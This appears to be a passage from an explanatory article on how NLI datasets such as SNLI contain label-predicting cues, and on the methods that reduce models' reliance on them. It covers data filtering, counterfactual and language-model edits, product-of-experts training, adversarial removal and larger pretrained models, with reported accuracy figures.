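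Deleting only enough pairs to balance the labels avoids the new cue but wastes data. A builder could keep only about 26 of the 682 contradictions if the 51 other pairs split evenly between entailment and neutral. "Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, almost always in a contradiction, so balancing would remove the phrase. Deleting all the Easy pairs would also remove many sound inferences, including the one from dogs to animals.

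Dataset builders can let a model choose which examples to delete, so they don't need to know the cues beforehand. But the filter removes only the cues that model can detect. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe an arms race in which larger models soon solve the filtered datasets. The best score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense built with such a filter, rose from 47% at its release to 93%.

Dataset cartography, a method by Swayamdipta and colleagues, selects pairs by how a model's confidence in the right label changes during training. WANLI's builders used it to choose examples for GPT-3 to imitate. Gardner and colleagues took the "ambiguous" SNLI pairs, on which confidence varied most, and balanced their labels. This subset, about 24% of the data, had far fewer words above the threshold than a random sample of the same size. They also cite the finding that models trained on such pairs generalise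 better than models trained on the whole set. The method needs no list of cues, but it discards about three quarters of the training pairs, and people may also disagree about some of the ambiguous pairs it keeps.

### Editing pairs so that the label changes

Researchers can add near-copies of pairs with different labels instead of deleting pairs. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowdworkers to write counterfactuals, which are versions of an SNLI pair edited as little as possible to fit each of the other two labels. In one task, workers changed the hypothesis and kept the premise.

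| Hypothesis | Label | Version |
|---|---|---|
| The man has no glasses. | contradiction | original |
| The man wears glasses. | entailment | edited |
| The man wears bifocals. | neutral | edited |

In another task, workers changed the premise and kept the hypothesis. For the same pair, a worker could write "An older man without glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise", which entails "The man has no glasses". The word "no" now appears in an entailment as well as a contradiction, so a model needs the premise to tell the two apart. With both premise edits added, each original hypothesis appears once with every label, so its words don't predict the label. The newly written hypotheses aren't balanced in this way, and the editors' habits can leave cues in them.

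The team edited about 1,670 training pairs, which produced 6,664 new pairs after other workers checked the labels. They then trained BERT on different mixtures and tested it on both original and edited pairs.

| Training pairs | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on edited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2% | 49.6% |
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 55.4% |
| 8,300 original and edited | 73.5% | 67.1% |
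| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 64.3% |

For the same number of training pairs, the edits raised accuracy by 11.7 points on edited pairs and lowered it by 4.3 points on ordinary ones. A hypothesis-only network's accuracy fell from 69% to 44% after the edits. But training on a large amount of unedited SNLI worked almost as well on the edited pairs and far better on the ordinary ones. Each revised sentence took about four minutes and cost $0.65, so editing half a million pairs would be very expensive.

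The edited test pairs also came from the same editing project as the edited training pairs, so the gain may partly reflect the editors' style. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested models on other inference data. Models trained on the edited data did no better than models trained on ordinary SNLI data of similar size, and were sometimes less robust on challenge examples.

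*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) offers an explanation. Workers who look for the smallest edit tend to change only a few of the features that matter. If they usually add or remove a "no", for example, the label changes while the actions, numbers and relationships stay the same, so a model can learn to ignore them.

Gardner and colleagues also warn against changing the label with every edit. When there are two labels, a word that the editor leaves alone then becomes associated with the opposite label in the edited text. They recommend edits that change the label about half the time. In a set of yes/no questions where about 43% of edits changed the label, most single-word cues disappeared. In a set of film reviews where every edit changed it, the cues were about as strong afterwards as before.

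### Language models as editors

In December 2025, Román Jaimes replaced the crowdworkers with language models:

1. Score every two-word phrase in SNLI by its PMI with a label, multiplied by the logarithm of how often the two occur together, and sample pairs containing the top phrases.
2. Ask GPT-5 mini to change each premise as little as possible so that the unchanged hypothesis gets a different label.
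3. Ask GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to check the result, and keep it only if both accept it.
4. Continue training a model that has already learned SNLI, using the chosen pairs, their edited versions and an equal number of random SNLI pairs, with a new random sample for each pass.

The hypothesis "A tall human standing" contains the phrase "tall human", which occurs 587 times in the training data, practically always with the label neutral, because captions rarely give a person's height. GPT-5 mini added "tall" to a premise about a man standing in front of a class, so that it entailed the hypothesis.

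The model was ELECTRA-small. The last column gives the share of 468 test pairs for which it labelled both the original and the edited version correctly.

| Training | SNLI development set | Original and edited pairs | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Then chosen and edited pairs | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Then chosen, edited and random SNLI pairs | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

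Mixing in ordinary pairs kept the whole gain and reduced the drop on SNLI from 5.3 points to 1.0. The phrase scores can identify cues that nobody named beforehand, but only if the cues are short phrases. The size of the gain is less certain, because the same language models produced the training and test pairs, and there are no results for the Hard subset or HANS.

The edits also leave a cue, because they never make a pair neutral. They turn entailments into contradictions, contradictions into entailments, and neutral pairs into either. In the edited test set, "nobody is" therefore occurs equally often in contradictions and entailments but not in neutral pairs, so it still rules out the neutral label. Neutral pairs make up only a sixth of that set, and a similar imbalance in training may explain part of the 5.3-point loss.

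### Multiplying by a biased model

Product-of-experts training leaves the data alone and changes what the model learns from it. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, developed versions of it for language tasks at about the same time. A biased model sees only the cue, which for SNLI usually means only the hypothesis. The main model sees both sentences. During training, the method multiplies their probabilities for each label *y* and rescales the results to sum to 1:

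*p*(*y*) = *b*(*y*) *m*(*y*) / Σₖ *b*(*k*) *m*(*k*)

where *b* is the biased model's probability and *m* the main model's. The training loss is −ln *p*(*y*) for the correct label, and only the main model learns from it. Afterwards, researchers discard the biased model and use the main one alone.

Suppose the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping" and the label is contradiction. The biased model gives contradiction 0.9 and the other labels 0.05 each, while the main model gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The products are 0.36, 0.015 and 0.015, so the combined probability of contradiction is 0.36 / 0.39 = 0.923. The loss falls from −ln 0.4 = 0.92 for the main model alone to −ln 0.923 = 0.08 for the combination. The table compares this case with a biased model that favors no label and one that gives a wrong label high probability.

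| Biased model's probability for the right label | Combined probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.923 | 0.08 |
| 0.33 | 0.400 | 0.92 |
| 0.05, with 0.9 on a wrong label | 0.066 | 2.72 |

The push on the main model's score for the right label is 1 minus the combined probability of that label. This push drops from 0.6 to 0.08 when the cue already gives the answer, so the main model learns little from that pair. It rises to 0.93 when the cue misleads.

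Clark and colleagues justify the multiplication by assuming that, once the label is known, the cue is independent of everything else in the example. When they broke this assumption in an artificial dataset, the main model learned to give too little probability to the label the cue pointed to. It gave that label 22.5% on average, when 33% would have been right because the cue was random in the test data. Letting the model learn how much weight to give the biased model for each example raised the average to 34.5%.

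Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also tried a debiased focal loss, which multiplies the ordinary loss by (1 − *b*)², so a pair counts for a hundredth as much if the biased model gives its correct label a probability of 0.9. Their results on SNLI follow, with figures from earlier work by Belinkov and colleagues for adversarial removal, which the next part explains.

| Training | BERT, full test | BERT, Hard | InferSent, full test | InferSent, Hard |
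|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.5% | 80.5% | 84.2% | 68.9% |
| Product of experts | 90.1% | 82.2% | 80.4% | 73.7% |
| Debiased focal loss | 89.6% | 83.0% | 73.5% | 73.1% |
| Adversarial removal, classifier version | – | – | 83.6% | 66.3% |
| Adversarial removal, data version | – | – | 78.3% | 55.6% |

For BERT, the product gained 1.6 points on the Hard subset and lost 0.4 overall. For InferSent, it gained 4.8 points on the Hard subset and lost 3.9 overall.

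The correction covers only the cue that the researcher chose. BERT trained on MultiNLI scored 61.9% on HANS without correction and 60.4% when corrected with a hypothesis-only biased model. A biased model built from word-overlap features raised the score to 66.3%, and using both biased models raised it to 68.0%. Correcting hypothesis cues also does not fix a difference in how two teams labelled their data. A BERT model trained on SNLI scored 57.1% on SICK with ordinary training and 57.3% with the product of experts.

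### When nobody has named the cue

*Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) uses a small model as the biased model. TinyBERT, with 4 million parameters to BERT's 110 million, takes both sentences as input but tends to learn the easiest patterns. The team examined 1,000 training pairs that TinyBERT had got confidently wrong. In 43% of them it had predicted contradiction for a hypothesis with a negation, and in another 43% it had predicted entailment for a pair with many shared words, so it had learned two known cues that nobody had specified.

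Training BERT on MultiNLI against this small model raised its accuracy on HANS's non-entailments from 26.7% to 56.4%. Accuracy on HANS's entailments fell from 98.1% to 81.1%, so the average rose by only about six points. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 84.5% to 81.4%, and the score on MultiNLI's Hard subset hardly changed. Adding the ordinary loss back in reduced both the gain on non-entailments and the loss on ordinary pairs, giving accuracies of 41.4% and 83.3%.

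*Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) describes a later method that also works without bias labels, but its gains were uneven. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 83.7% on the non-entailments that test word overlap, but only from 10.0% to 26.4% on those where the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, which is still far below chance.

### A 2026 result on SNLI

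*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, from April 2026, trained ELECTRA-small on all of SNLI. Ordinary training reached 89.30% accuracy and product-of-experts training 89.10%, a difference of about 20 test pairs. The product-of-experts model agreed less often with a hypothesis-only model, but this is weak evidence that it relied less on cues, because the paper gives the hypothesis-only baseline as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in others, and Román Jaimes got 61.6% with the same architecture.

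The paper weights each pair by 1/(*c*^1.5 + *ε*), where *c* is the biased model's highest probability for any label and *ε* is a small constant, rather than using the product formula its title suggests. The weight is the same whether the biased model is right or wrong, so pairs on which the cue is confidently misleading count for less here, whereas the product emphasises them. The paper describes its comparison of different exponents as simulated. On 150 test pairs with negation and high word overlap, the corrected model scored 82.7% against 78.9%, a gap of about six pairs. Without a score on the Hard subset, it is difficult to tell whether the method made the model more robust.

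### Erasing the cue from the representation

Adversarial removal is meant to keep a network's sentence vectors from recording the cue. In the classifier version, a second classifier learns to predict the label from the hypothesis vector, while the encoder learns to make it fail. The researcher has to know where the cue is, in this case the hypothesis. When Belinkov and colleagues applied the two versions to InferSent, both scored lower than ordinary training on the full test set and on the Hard subset, where the drops were 2.6 and 13.3 points.

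Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues suggest that the task requires some of the information that a hypothesis-only model uses. An experiment by Joshi and colleagues supports this. They gradually erased a feature from RoBERTa-large's vectors until a simple classifier could no longer detect it. Erasing word overlap sharply lowered accuracy on non-entailments with many shared words. Erasing an artificial cue, "!!" added mostly to neutral hypotheses, did almost no harm, since the marks had nothing to do with the inference. A classifier could detect overlap 90.5% of the time before training with a product of experts and 91.3% of the time afterwards, which suggests that the method changes how a model uses the feature without removing it.

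### Using a larger pretrained model

Replacing the model can help more than correcting its training. On SNLI's Hard subset, BERT with ordinary training beat InferSent by 11.6 points, while training with a product of experts added 4.8 points to InferSent and 1.6 to BERT. Joshi and colleagues trained two models on MultiNLI in the ordinary way and compared them on pairs with high word overlap.

| Model | HANS non-entailments | MultiNLI non-entailments with high overlap |
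|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12.9% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.2% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa-large did about as well on HANS's non-entailments as Sanh and colleagues' corrected BERT, without the corrected model's drop in accuracy on ordinary pairs or on HANS's entailments. This approach required a larger model, but nobody had to identify a cue. Comparisons between papers are rough because HANS scores vary a lot even between runs of the same model. Sanh and colleagues' uncorrected BERT averaged 26.7% over six runs, with a standard deviation of about six points.

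The gap between the columns also complicates the use of HANS to measure reliance on overlap. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as passives and "Probably the artists saw the authors". A model may fail on these because it rarely saw them in training, and balancing the overlap cue would not add the missing examples. When Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large only on high-overlap pairs with balanced labels, it did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailments. Low-overlap entailments often require knowledge of the world, such as that northern Canada is cold, while high-overlap ones may require only knowing that "whole" and "entire" mean the same thing.
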